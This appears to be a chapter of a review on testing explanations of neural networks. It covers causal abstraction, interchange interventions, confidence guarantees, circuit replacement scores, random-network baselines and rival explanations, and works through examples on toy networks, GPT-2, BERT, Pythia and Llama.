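Most tests of this kind rest on causal abstraction. A simple causal model is a causal abstraction of a detailed one if, given a mapping between their states, corresponding interventions on the two models have corresponding effects.

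### Two causal models and two maps

The definition needs four things:

1. A detailed causal model, L. Here this is the network itself, whose variables are its activations.
2. A simpler causal model, H, which is the explanation.
3. A state map, τ, which translates each state of the network into a state of the explanation.
4. An intervention map, ω, which translates interventions on the network into interventions on the explanation.

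One can now get to a result by two routes. The first is to intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the final state with τ. The second is to translate the intervention with ω and carry it out in the explanation. The explanation is an exact abstraction if both routes always end in the same place. In symbols, for every input u and every permitted intervention i,

τ(L(u, i)) = H(u′, ω(i))

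where L(u, i) is the state that the network reaches on input u under intervention i, and u′ is the same input in the explanation's terms.

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) also requires every state of the explanation to correspond to at least one state of the network. It considers only permitted interventions, because some interventions make no sense at the simpler level. Under the ideal gas law, for example, it is unclear what it would mean to change the temperature while holding both the pressure and the volume constant.

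### A network that adds three numbers

Suppose a small network takes three numbers a, b and c, and computes

p = a + 2b, q = b, r = c, and then the output y = p − q + r.

Someone explains the network as adding the first two numbers to get S = a + b, then adding the third number, c, to get the output. The state map sets S = p − q and c = r.

For the inputs 1, 2 and 4, the network computes p = 5, q = 2 and r = 4, and outputs 7. If we then set p to 11 and q to 3, the network outputs 11 − 3 + 4 = 12. By the state map, this intervention sets S to 8, so the explanation also gives 8 + 4 = 12. The network and the explanation agree for any other values too, because the network uses p and q only through their difference. The explanation is therefore an exact abstraction.

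Setting p to 10 and q to 2 is a different intervention on the network but the same one on the explanation, and the output is again 12. Setting p alone isn't permitted, because S would still depend on q.

### Allowing for error

Few explanations of real networks would pass this test exactly. Beckers and colleagues therefore replace equality with a distance d between the two results, and take the largest distance as the error:

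error = max over u and i of d( τ(L(u, i)), H(u′, ω(i)) )

If this is at most α, the explanation is an approximate abstraction with tolerance α. A tolerance of zero gives the exact definition. The user chooses d, since two researchers may care about different variables.

Measuring error by the worst case can be too strict. Someone could set a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. A heater with a fan is very unlikely to do this, and a simple model of the room needn't cover it. Beckers and colleagues offer measures that average the error over inputs, or over the different ways of carrying out an intervention, weighted by how likely each is. Another measure is the probability that the error exceeds a chosen size.

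These versions can give very different results. Suppose that under intervention a network's output matches the explanation's prediction 92% of the time and is 10 below it the other 8%. The average error is 0.8, the largest is 10, and the probability of an error of 1 or more is 8%. With a tolerance of 1, the explanation is accurate enough if we use the average error, but not if we use the largest, which is ten times the tolerance.

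### Swapping states between runs

Setting part of a network to an arbitrary value may put the network in a state it never normally reaches. An interchange intervention instead uses values from a real run. The researcher runs the network on one input, the donor, copies part of the internal state from that run, and pastes it into the run on another input. The researcher then makes the matching swap in the explanation and compares its output with the network's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of swaps for which the two outputs agree.

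The first input is 1, 2 and 4, and the donor is 5, 3 and 9. In the donor run S is 8, so after the swap the explanation gives 8 + 4 = 12. The network's p and q are 11 and 3 in the donor run, and pasting them into the first run also gives 12.

A second network adds b and c first, then adds a. It gives the same outputs as the first network for all ordinary inputs. In the donor run it holds the values 5 (for a) and 12 (for b + c). Pasting in the 5 gives 5 + 6 = 11, pasting in the 12 gives 1 + 12 = 13, and pasting in both gives 17. If the explanation were right, the output would be 12, so the explanation is wrong for this network wherever one looks for S.

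The score compares only the outputs, so it can miss an explanation that gets the intermediate values wrong. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that doubles a number and adds 3. The wrong explanation is that it triples the number, takes two thirds of the result and adds 3. For an input of 6, the system's intermediate value is 12 and the explanation's is 18, but both arrive at 15. Swapping intermediate values between runs never reveals the difference.

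Whether this is a mistake depends on the state map. The claim that the system holds the number 18 is false, but the explanation is exact if the map multiplies the system's intermediate value by 1.5. As with the key for a scientific model, people should fix the map before the test. They should also keep it simple, because a complicated enough map can produce a high score even for a random network.

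### What 92 agreements out of 100 are worth

Suppose a researcher trains a larger network to add three numbers written in digits, tests the same explanation with 100 swaps, and finds that the network's output matches the explanation's prediction in 92 of them. The 95% interval for the true score runs from about 85% to 96%. This interval accounts only for the random choice of swaps.

Suppose also that 10 of the 100 swaps need a carry, because the last digits of the copied sum and the third number add up to ten or more. All 8 failures are among these 10.

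| Swaps | Agreements | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92 of 100 | 92% | 85% to 96% |
| Without a carry | 90 of 90 | 100% | 96% to 100% |
| With a carry | 2 of 10 | 20% | 6% to 51% |

The average of 92% hides the fact that the explanation seems right about sums without a carry but is wrong about carrying. The average also depends on how the researcher picked the numbers. If every digit had been equally likely, 45% of the swaps would have needed a carry, and the same explanation of the same network would have scored about 64%.

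A sample can also miss a rare failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a researcher needs 29 tests if one swap in ten fails, 299 if one in a hundred fails, and about 3,000 if one in a thousand fails. No sample establishes the worst case, though algebra does for the first small network. Nobody can do that algebra by hand for a network with billions of weights.

### Guarantees for people who keep looking

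The interval of 85% to 96% also assumes that the researcher decided in advance to make 100 swaps. In practice, people watch the score as it comes in and may stop when it looks good, which makes ordinary intervals unreliable. If someone runs a standard statistical test five times as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, presents intervals that remain valid however often people look and whenever they stop. The researcher first has to state which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and choose a score between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the true average after n tests lies within

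√( ln(2/δₙ) / 2n ), where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²),

of the measured one. Here δ is the acceptable chance of being wrong, which is 5% for a 95% interval. Each look uses up a small part of it, δₙ, and the parts add up to δ even if the looking never ends. The price is a wide interval. After 100 tests the margin is 26 percentage points, so 92 agreements would guarantee only that the true score is above 66%.

A second version is much tighter when the results vary little. It gives each possible value of the true score an imaginary gambler, who starts with one coin and bets against that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 coins. Researchers can therefore reject any value whose gambler reaches 20 coins. For a value of 90%, if the gambler always makes the largest bet that Asiaee allows, each agreement multiplies the gambler's money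 by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 1.05, so 62 agreements in a row are enough to reject that value.

Asiaee tried both versions on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The explanations were smaller networks that kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer, chosen or merged by four different methods. Each test swapped a random selection of the remaining units between two pictures. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best of the twelve small networks agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. The gambling method needed 64 tests to certify a score of at least 90%, compared with 1,141 for the simple method.

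When each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, the same small network's score fell to 68.9%, and none of the twelve came near 90%. Only the interventions had changed, so anyone who quotes the 99% should add that it applies to mild interventions.

Researchers may also oversample cases where they expect failures, provided they weight the results to correct for it. Suppose that swaps with a carry make up 10% of the swaps the claim covers, but the researcher makes them half of the sample. Each swap with a carry gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each of the others gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If 40 of 50 swaps with a carry fail and none of the other 50 do, the estimated failure rate is 40 × 0.2/100 = 8%, the same as before. But the score for carrying is now based on 50 swaps, so its ordinary interval narrows from 6–51% to 11–33%.

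People who test many explanations and report the best need a stricter standard. With 20 candidates, the Bonferroni correction lowers the allowed chance of error for each from 5% to 0.25%.

Asiaee notes that these guarantees concern the estimate, and that a researcher can very precisely estimate the wrong quantity. Someone who found a narrow interval around 92% would still miss the problem with carrying unless they scored those swaps separately.

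### Removing everything outside a circuit

Anyone who says that a circuit explains how a network does a task also claims that the rest of the network doesn't matter for that task. The obvious test is to remove the rest and see whether the circuit still does the task.

Researchers often "remove" the parts of a network outside the circuit by replacing their activations with those from a similar sentence with a different answer, called the corrupted prompt. If John gives a drink to Mary in the original sentence, Mary might give a drink to John in the corrupted one. The circuit then processes the original sentence, while the rest of the network has the activations produced by the corrupted one.

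Let g be how much higher the network scores "Mary" than "John" as the next word. The measure is

recovery = (g in the test − g corrupted) / (g original − g corrupted)

If g is 3 for the original sentence, −3 for the corrupted one and 2.4 in the test, the recovery is 5.4/6, or 90%. Asiaee counts anything above 100% as 100% and anything below zero as zero. Without this rule, recoveries of 130% and 70% would average to 100%, although the circuit did not reproduce the original g in either case.

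Asiaee ran a related test on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language network with about 124 million weights. The circuits had 3 to 13 attention heads, the parts that move information from one word to another. The 13-head circuit had an average recovery of 97.2%, and Asiaee used the gambling method to certify after 357 tests that the average was above 95%. A three-head circuit reached 96.4%.

Three heads do almost as well as thirteen in this version of the test because the activations pasted into them already contain the answer. The researcher takes these activations from a run on the original sentence and pastes them into a run on the corrupted one. The whole network helped to produce them, and the three heads are the ones that move the name to the output. If the heads had to compute their own activations, with everything before them corrupted, they would probably do much worse.

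The 96.4% is good evidence that these heads pass on the answer, but not that they compute it. A researcher who reports a circuit's score should say which version of the test produced it.

### Trying the measures on systems with known structure

People seldom know the correct explanation of a trained network, so it is hard to test whether a measure can identify a wrong one. To make this possible, Méloux and colleagues built a set of ten simulated systems whose correct explanations are known. The systems include a gas of interacting particles, a population of predators and prey, the MOS 6502 microprocessor, and a small network compiled from a program for ranking numbers. They also made wrong explanations for each system and compared more than thirty measures. Measures that only compare outputs, or only check what information is present, did not reliably distinguish correct explanations from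 wrong ones, and measures based on causal abstraction did best.

The team then designed six harder cases, in which the wrong explanation fits ordinary data or fails only under particular interventions. In one, the explanation is that the output is on whenever part m is on. But a hidden backup path also turns the output on if exactly one of two other parts is on. This happens only when somebody disturbs those parts, which the explanation leaves out as irrelevant.

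Méloux and colleagues propose a measure called the causal abstraction error, which averages the mismatch over a sample of interventions. Some of these interventions disturb the parts that the explanation leaves out. The measure detected all six errors, but it missed two, including the backup path, when those disturbances were omitted. Interchange intervention accuracy detected only two of the six.

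This is a strong argument for disturbing the parts that an explanation leaves out. It is weaker evidence for this measure, because the same team designed both the measure and the cases. Also, the explanation left nothing out in most of the ten main systems, so there was nothing extra to disturb.

One of the six cases is also open to dispute. It has an internal variable that can take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, but ordinary inputs only produce 0 or 2. The explanation is wrong only about what happens when the variable is set to 1, and Méloux and colleagues count it as invalid. It is still good for predicting the system's ordinary behaviour. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, someone with that aim could exclude setting the variable to 1 from the permitted interventions, but someone who plans to edit the system would have to include it.

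For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a wrong explanation reliably. The number needed depended on how rarely the explanation failed, not on the complexity of the network. One explanation tested on the ranking network was wrong only when the first number was the smallest, which happens once in ℓ times for a list of ℓ numbers. Detecting this error reliably took about 2.5ℓ interventions, or 38 for a list of fifteen.

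Méloux and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of explanations built in stages, such as a circuit that somebody then summarizes as an algorithm. With a suitable measure of distance and matching choices of interventions, the average error of the whole explanation is at most the sum of the average errors of its stages. If the circuit has an error of 0.03 as an account of the network, and the algorithm has an error of 0.05 as an account of the circuit, the algorithm's error as an account of the network is at most 0.08.

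### A bound for explanations learned from data

All these tests require someone to propose an explanation first. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) instead use a program that learns one from the network's activations. The program looks for a small number of "factors", each of which sums up how one group of units affects another, and learns them by predicting each unit's activation from the factors.

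Saulus and colleagues define the error of the result as the average distance between the two routes, over a chosen set of interventions and inputs. They prove that

average abstraction error ≤ K × (average squared error in predicting the units)

provided that small changes in the units and factors never have unlimited effects. (They state the bound in terms of the training score, which amounts to this when every unit is equally noisy.) Better predictions therefore lower the ceiling on the abstraction error. This is helpful, because the program can measure its prediction errors during training, while nobody can compare it with an explanation that nobody knows.

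However, K can be very large. The proof follows errors from one factor to the next, and each step can double them. Suppose a chain of factors has one unit between each factor and the next, a change of 1 in any value changes the next by at most 1, and the squared error in predicting each unit is r. The proof then limits the first factor's squared error to 2r, the second's to 2r + 2 × 2r = 6r, the third's to 14r and the tenth's to 2,046r. The bound gives good reason to expect training to help, but it would rarely be enough to show that a particular explanation of a deep network is accurate. Because it limits only the average error, it also doesn't rule out rare failures such as the carries.

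The program did fairly well on simulated systems whose factors were known. In the 13 settings where it should in theory be able to recover the factors up to a change of scale, the average correlation between the learned and true factors was 0.83.

Saulus and colleagues also tried it on five small networks that decide whether a number below a million is divisible by 6. One learned factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number is even. The match with divisibility by 3 was much weaker, at 0.32 on a scale of dependence from 0 to 1, though unrelated properties such as divisibility by 7 scored at most 0.14. The networks may have found a shortcut that works only up to a million. The team has not yet tested whether changing the learned factors changes what these networks do, so the figures are evidence that the networks contain the information, but not that they use it.

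### How much of a large network a replacement reproduces

Researchers often turn an explanation of a large language network into a working replacement for it. These networks alternate between attention and blocks called MLPs, which process the information at each word. A transcoder is a second network that learns to imitate an MLP using a small number of active features, each of which researchers hope people can interpret. Replacing every MLP with transcoders gives a version of the network that is easier to study, and researchers can then test how much of the original's behaviour it reproduces.

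*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) separates two questions.

 

We can measure the accuracy of a replacement network built from transcoders in two ways. We can test how well each transcoder imitates its own MLP when it receives the original network's activations. We can also test how well the whole replacement works when each part takes its input from the parts before it, so that errors can build up. The second test matters more if people want to intervene on the replacement and expect the original to respond in the same way.

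*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, reports that a full replacement for a network gave the same most likely next word as the original for only about half of the prompts from a large collection of text.

Researchers who study a single prompt usually keep the attention patterns from the original run and, at each layer, add back whatever the transcoders got wrong. The corrected replacement then matches the original exactly on that prompt, however bad the transcoders are, so the match is no evidence for the explanation. Similarly, subtracting 2.53 bar from the ideal gas law's prediction gives the right pressure for a mole of carbon dioxide in 1 litre at 300 K, but the same subtraction gives a negative pressure at 22.4 litres.

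A better measure is how much the explanation depends on the corrections. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that travels from the input words to the output without passing through any correction. The *completeness score* is the average share of each part's direct incoming influence that comes from features rather than corrections.

| Source | Network | Replacement score | Completeness score |
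|---|---|---|---|
| *CLT-Forge* (2026) | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), best method | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, standard method | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.577 | 0.894 |

The completeness scores are much higher because they cover only one step. If 90.2% of the influence at each step comes from features, about 60% (0.902⁵) avoids corrections over five steps. Real paths vary in length, but this roughly explains how a completeness score of 0.90 can occur alongside a score of 0.62.

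The methods and prompts differ as well as the network sizes, so the table doesn't show that larger networks are harder to explain. The Qwen figures are averages over 100 prompts that the network completed correctly with a fairly rare word, so they are little evidence of how well the method explains the network's mistakes.

The 62% score measures influence on particular prompts, with the attention patterns taken as given, so it also doesn't show that 62% of the network's behaviour has an explanation. Similarly, agreement on half of the prompts doesn't mean that the replacement explains half of the network. The replacement may produce the right word through different steps, or get most of the steps right and narrowly miss the word.

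How much the remainder matters depends on the claim. Suppose a researcher finds that a feature for "Texas" helps to produce the answer "Austin". The 38% of influence that passes through corrections doesn't refute this finding, and the researcher can test it by changing the feature's contribution in the original network. A claim that the network does *not* use some piece of information, such as a loan applicant's race, is much harder to support, because the network could be using that information through the corrections. A claim to have found the whole mechanism is much harder to support for the same reason.

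## Checking that a high score is not an artefact

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. In a standard analysis of the time, parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the photographs. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, and the researchers tested each cube separately without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 cubes are tested and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, about 500 will seem to respond.

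Explanations of neural networks are open to similar mistakes. The paper shows this with the language network BERT, using random weights in place of the trained ones. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and found several correlations, significant at the usual 5% level, between its activations and whether each review was favourable. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations, and it did better than guessing.

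With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 is significant at the 5% level, and about 30 of 600 such tests will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction should remove most of these. The probe's success is harder to dismiss. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn that the activations produced by "superb" tend to go with favourable reviews. The activations then contain the information even though the network did nothing to work it out.

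### Four kinds of failure

The paper separates four problems that people often lump together.

*Estimation error* comes from limited data or too many tests, as with the salmon. A different sample of sentences would give a different answer.

*Misspecification* means that no explanation of the permitted kind fits well. Suppose a network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. If a researcher considers only explanations that add up a fixed contribution from each input, the best of them predicts 0.5 every time. It still looks good compared with the other additive explanations, because they fit even worse.

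*Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit the available evidence equally well. More evidence of the same kind doesn't help to choose between them.

The remaining problem is a mismatch between what people measure and what they claim. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example. A small language network answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected units to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units had almost no effect. The network therefore depends on the selected units, but there is no sign that they store the names of capitals. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, and replacing them with activations from questions about other capitals hardly changed the preference.

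### Declaring what would count as success

The first check is to state three things before looking for an explanation: the questions it has to answer, the explanations that are admissible, and the measure of error. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D is the chosen measure of error. Many existing scores have this form. The intervention score, for example, is 1 − L(e) when the questions are all the possible swaps between runs and D is 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one.

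Once somebody has fixed these three things, the network determines which explanation does best. Researchers can still choose questions that suit the explanation they favour, but readers can at least see that they did. If several explanations fit perfectly, researchers can't single one out by dropping questions, because every explanation that fit before will still fit. The paper does not ask for any of this in exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses.

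### Comparing with a network that has learned nothing

The next check is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as a combination of features, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language networks with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Another language network described each feature based on text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages activate the feature.

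In many settings, especially with larger networks, the features of random networks scored about as well as those of trained ones. The score fell to about chance when the researchers replaced the numbers that represent each word with fresh noise at every occurrence, so the test can give a low score. The test therefore detects some kind of order in the activations, but a high score doesn't show that the network learned it.

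A likely reason is that a given word always enters the network as the same numbers, which even random weights turn into a recognizable pattern. Features in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers. The average score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained networks.

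*The Dead Salmons* turns the comparison into a statistical test:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

Suppose an explanation of a trained network scores 92%. If 3 of 20 random networks reach that score under the same analysis, p is 4/21, or 19%, which is weak evidence that the score is not an artefact. If none do, p is 1/21, or 4.8%.

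The paper applies the test to probes, with 100 random networks for each task.

| What the probe reads | Network | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is favourable | BERT | every layer does better | no layer is clearly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | every layer does better | only the middle layers are clearly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia, 160 million weights | every layer does better | the final layers are clearly better |

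For the places, the random networks kept the trained numbers for each word but had random weights everywhere else. Those numbers alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. So the trained layers add something, though much less than they would appear to if compared with guessing.

Comparison with a random network is a weak test, as the paper says, so an explanation can pass it and still be wrong. The comparison should also match the claim. For example, a researcher can find out whether one block of a network matters by randomizing only that block. In the study of capital cities, the claim was that the 12 units store facts, so the right comparison was with activations from other questions, not with random units.

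### Looking for rival explanations

Even if an explanation's score beats every random network, many other explanations may have the same score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR. They tested every possible circuit in it and found 85 that gave the right outputs without the rest of the network. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from two algorithms and searched the network for places that matched them. They found 159 matches with perfect intervention scores, including at least one for each algorithm.

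One unit can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is the sum of two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. Someone who counts anything above 0.5 as "on" will say that the unit computes "at least one input is 1", while someone who sets the threshold at 1.5 will say that it computes "both inputs are 1". The rest of the explanation has to fit the chosen threshold, but often more than one threshold works.

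These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by a single harmless connection count as two explanations. But algorithms for XOR can differ in substance. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, while another checks whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is. When both inputs are 1, both checks in the first algorithm give 1, and both in the second give 0.

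Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks. As they increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

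These are toy networks. Nobody can search a large network exhaustively, but researchers can still look for a second explanation. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each chose the right name every time with all connections outside it switched off. They later found 20 such circuits. Another circuit had only three connections, and for each of these, the search could find a good circuit that didn't use it.

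Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, but the network then picks the right name only 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing. This suggests that the second circuit is not simply a spare. Either it needs the 96 connections it shares with the first, or the rest of the network interferes with it.

Yavuz found rival explanations within a single group of units. Three language networks answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 units from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" often made a network rank "Simba" above "Scar". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 units. The full group changed the answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no units in common could each change it on its own.

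Different circuits can provide the same explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits in Pythia networks that have different parts but implement identical functions. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices that a researcher could defend either way, and finds that the resulting circuits are not interchangeable. Anyone who finds two circuits should therefore check whether any intervention makes their outputs differ. If one does, at most one circuit can be a complete account.

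### Restricting the map between network and algorithm

Researchers who test an algorithm have to choose a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's steps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this choice can make the test worthless. They assume that:

1. the possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can;
2. different inputs produce different activations at every layer;
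3. at every layer, some activations would produce each possible output;
4. the network has enough units and layers to fit in the algorithm's steps in the right order;
5. the network solves the task.

If the map may be as complicated as one likes, then any algorithm for the task gets a perfect score on swaps between runs.

This is because the map can compute the algorithm's output itself. Under the second assumption, the activations uniquely identify the input, so a complicated enough map can look up the inputs involved in a swap and what the algorithm would output. Under the third assumption, it can then produce activations that make the network give that output.

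The proof shows only that such a map exists, so the team also tried to train one. In one task, a network had to decide whether two pairs of items were either both matched or both unmatched. With the most complicated map, an untrained network scored over 80% on how well it implemented an algorithm for this task, while guessing would score about 50%. In the task with names, untrained Pythia networks scored 100%, although they couldn't do the task at all. This goes beyond the proof, which assumes that the network solves the task. Linear maps, which just take weighted sums of activations, came close to a perfect score only when the network had finished training.

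Testing the map on new cases helps if they are different enough. The complicated maps worked on new sentences but failed when all the names were new too, so they had not captured a general rule.

Most researchers allow only linear maps, which is reasonable if networks store information linearly, but the evidence for that is incomplete. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a large pretrained language network that stores one of an algorithm's variables non-linearly, though small networks trained to repeat sequences do. A high score with a linear map can't show that storage is linear, because researchers already assume this when they use the map. They can compare simple and complicated maps, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh a map's simplicity against its score.

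Even a linear map can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B, a language network, adds two-digit numbers. The team found two dimensions of its activations that seemed to record whether to carry a one. If the network really stored the carry there, copying the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64, which has one, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Swaps of this kind usually had this effect. But when the team removed the two dimensions, the network still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before.

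The map had joined two unrelated directions in the activations. One differs between sums with and without a carry, and the other raises or lowers the answer by ten. This is like connecting a thermometer to a heater and concluding that the house already had a thermostat. The small drop in accuracy isn't conclusive, since other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a missing one. Still, removing the component one has found is an easy test, and the problem would have gone unnoticed if the only evidence had been a high score on swaps.

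### Reporting uncertainty about the explanation

An interval around a score shows how well one explanation fits, but not which others fit too. *The Dead Salmons* therefore asks researchers to report the whole set of explanations that the evidence allows, and how the result changes with the data, the settings and the random starting point of the analysis.

Suppose a researcher repeats a search for a circuit on 100 resampled sets of sentences. One attention head appears in 98 of the circuits, a second in 40 and a third in the other 60. The first seems to belong in the circuit. If adding sentences settles which of the other two belongs, the problem is estimation error. If the split stays at 40 to 60 no matter how many are added, either head may be enough without the other, and the researcher should report that rather than publish whichever circuit came up first.

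This need not cost much, because resampling can reuse activations that the researcher has already recorded.

### When two explanations still fit

*The Dead Salmons* includes a small network with two rival explanations. The input is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one unit is 1. Circuit A contains only unit A, with B switched off, and circuit B contains only unit B. Both circuits give the right output for both inputs, but they can give different outputs when someone sets a unit by hand.

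| Input | Intervention | Network | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit with both units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A realist about explanations holds that a network implements a particular algorithm and that researchers should try to find it. Before the interventions, a realist would say that the evidence is insufficient. That would be right, because each circuit with only one of the units gets two of the four interventions wrong, while the circuit with both gets all four right. The interventions to try are obvious in this example, but in a large network a second route may operate only in certain contexts, and researchers may never think of the test that reveals it.

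It is also possible that no test would help. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which assume different basic quantities but make identical predictions. A realist can reply that these are two descriptions of the same facts. A realist can't say this about circuits A and B, because they make different predictions.

A pragmatist judges explanations by their use and can accept several at once. The interventions don't make circuit A any less useful for predicting the output of the intact network. But someone who uses it to turn the output off will set A to 0 and find that the output is still 1. So a pragmatist needs the same interventions as a realist whenever the purpose includes changing the network. *The Dead Salmons* takes the pragmatist view but warns that a test of usefulness can also produce false discoveries if nobody compares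 the result with a random network.

Others choose between rival explanations by their explanatory virtues, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi define as properties that reliably indicate truth. One is simplicity, which they measure by the number of things an explanation assumes, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. Circuits A and B score the same on all three measures because they are mirror images. The correct explanation has two units instead of one, so someone choosing the simpler explanation would pick either circuit over it.

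Two of their other virtues do better, but only once the new results are in. An explanation is fruitful if it predicts data that were not available when somebody proposed it, and both single-unit circuits fail on half of the interventions. It is hard to vary if no small change would improve the balance between its fit and its complexity, which they write as

log(probability of the data, given the explanation) − complexity

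Before the interventions, adding unit B to circuit A makes it more complex without improving the fit, so circuit A seems hard to vary. Suppose that an explanation gives a 99% probability to the output it predicts and a 1% probability to any output it rules out. Circuit A's two wrong predictions then add about 13 bits to the length needed to encode the outputs. Adding unit B corrects both predictions, so the unit is worth including unless describing it takes more than about 13 bits.

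It still makes sense to test the simpler explanation first. If time or money runs out while circuits A and B both fit the data, a researcher should report that either unit is enough to produce the output, and that nobody has yet tested changing only one of them.

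## Deciding whether an explanation of a network also explains the world

Scientists often train a network on data about something they want to understand, such as a disease, and then explain the network in the hope of learning about the disease. Suppose a network identifies from chest X-rays which patients have an infection, and a heat map correctly shows that it relies on a pale patch in the lower lung. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that these findings do not establish that the infection causes such patches, however accurate the network and the heat map are.

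### Two verdicts and a third question

Oh and Jin describe a chain in which each arrow means that one thing approximates another:

phenomenon ← network ← explanation

A faithful explanation accurately describes how a network reaches its predictions, and the network is reliable if those predictions match what happens in the world. Scientists who hope to learn about a phenomenon from a network also need to know whether the network reaches its predictions in the same way as the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

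People check reliability by comparing predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by examining the network. Neither requires examining how the phenomenon works, so better scores on both still leave open whether the explanation also explains the phenomenon. Oh and Jin support this with three cases, each with wider agreement between the network and the phenomenon than the last.

### When the network relies on the wrong thing

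In the first case, a 2021 study, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on X-rays that were not in their training data. Heat maps showed that the networks relied partly on the edges of the image and on the markers that label the patient's left or right side. The heat maps were right about this, since swapping the marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size.

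The marker has nothing to do with the disease, and it helped the networks only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The heat maps showed the marker in the same way as a cloudy patch in the lung. People could tell that the marker was irrelevant only because they already knew something about X-rays and lungs.

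Tests at new hospitals exposed this mistake because the pattern broke there, but they can't expose a mistake based on a pattern that holds everywhere. In the second case, sick patients hold their bodies slightly differently from healthy ones wherever X-rays are taken. A network that relies on posture therefore makes the same predictions as one that relies on the lungs for every available image, so the two get the same score on every test.

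Researchers could tell the two networks apart with an X-ray of a sick patient who has a healthy patient's posture. Since no such patient turns up, they would have to edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Either way, they need to know something about the disease or the ward beforehand.

A faithful explanation would still be useful here, because it would show which network uses posture, and a radiologist would be suspicious of that network. It is less useful when nobody knows whether a feature matters, which is often why scientists turn to networks.

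### Two ways to predict a falling ball

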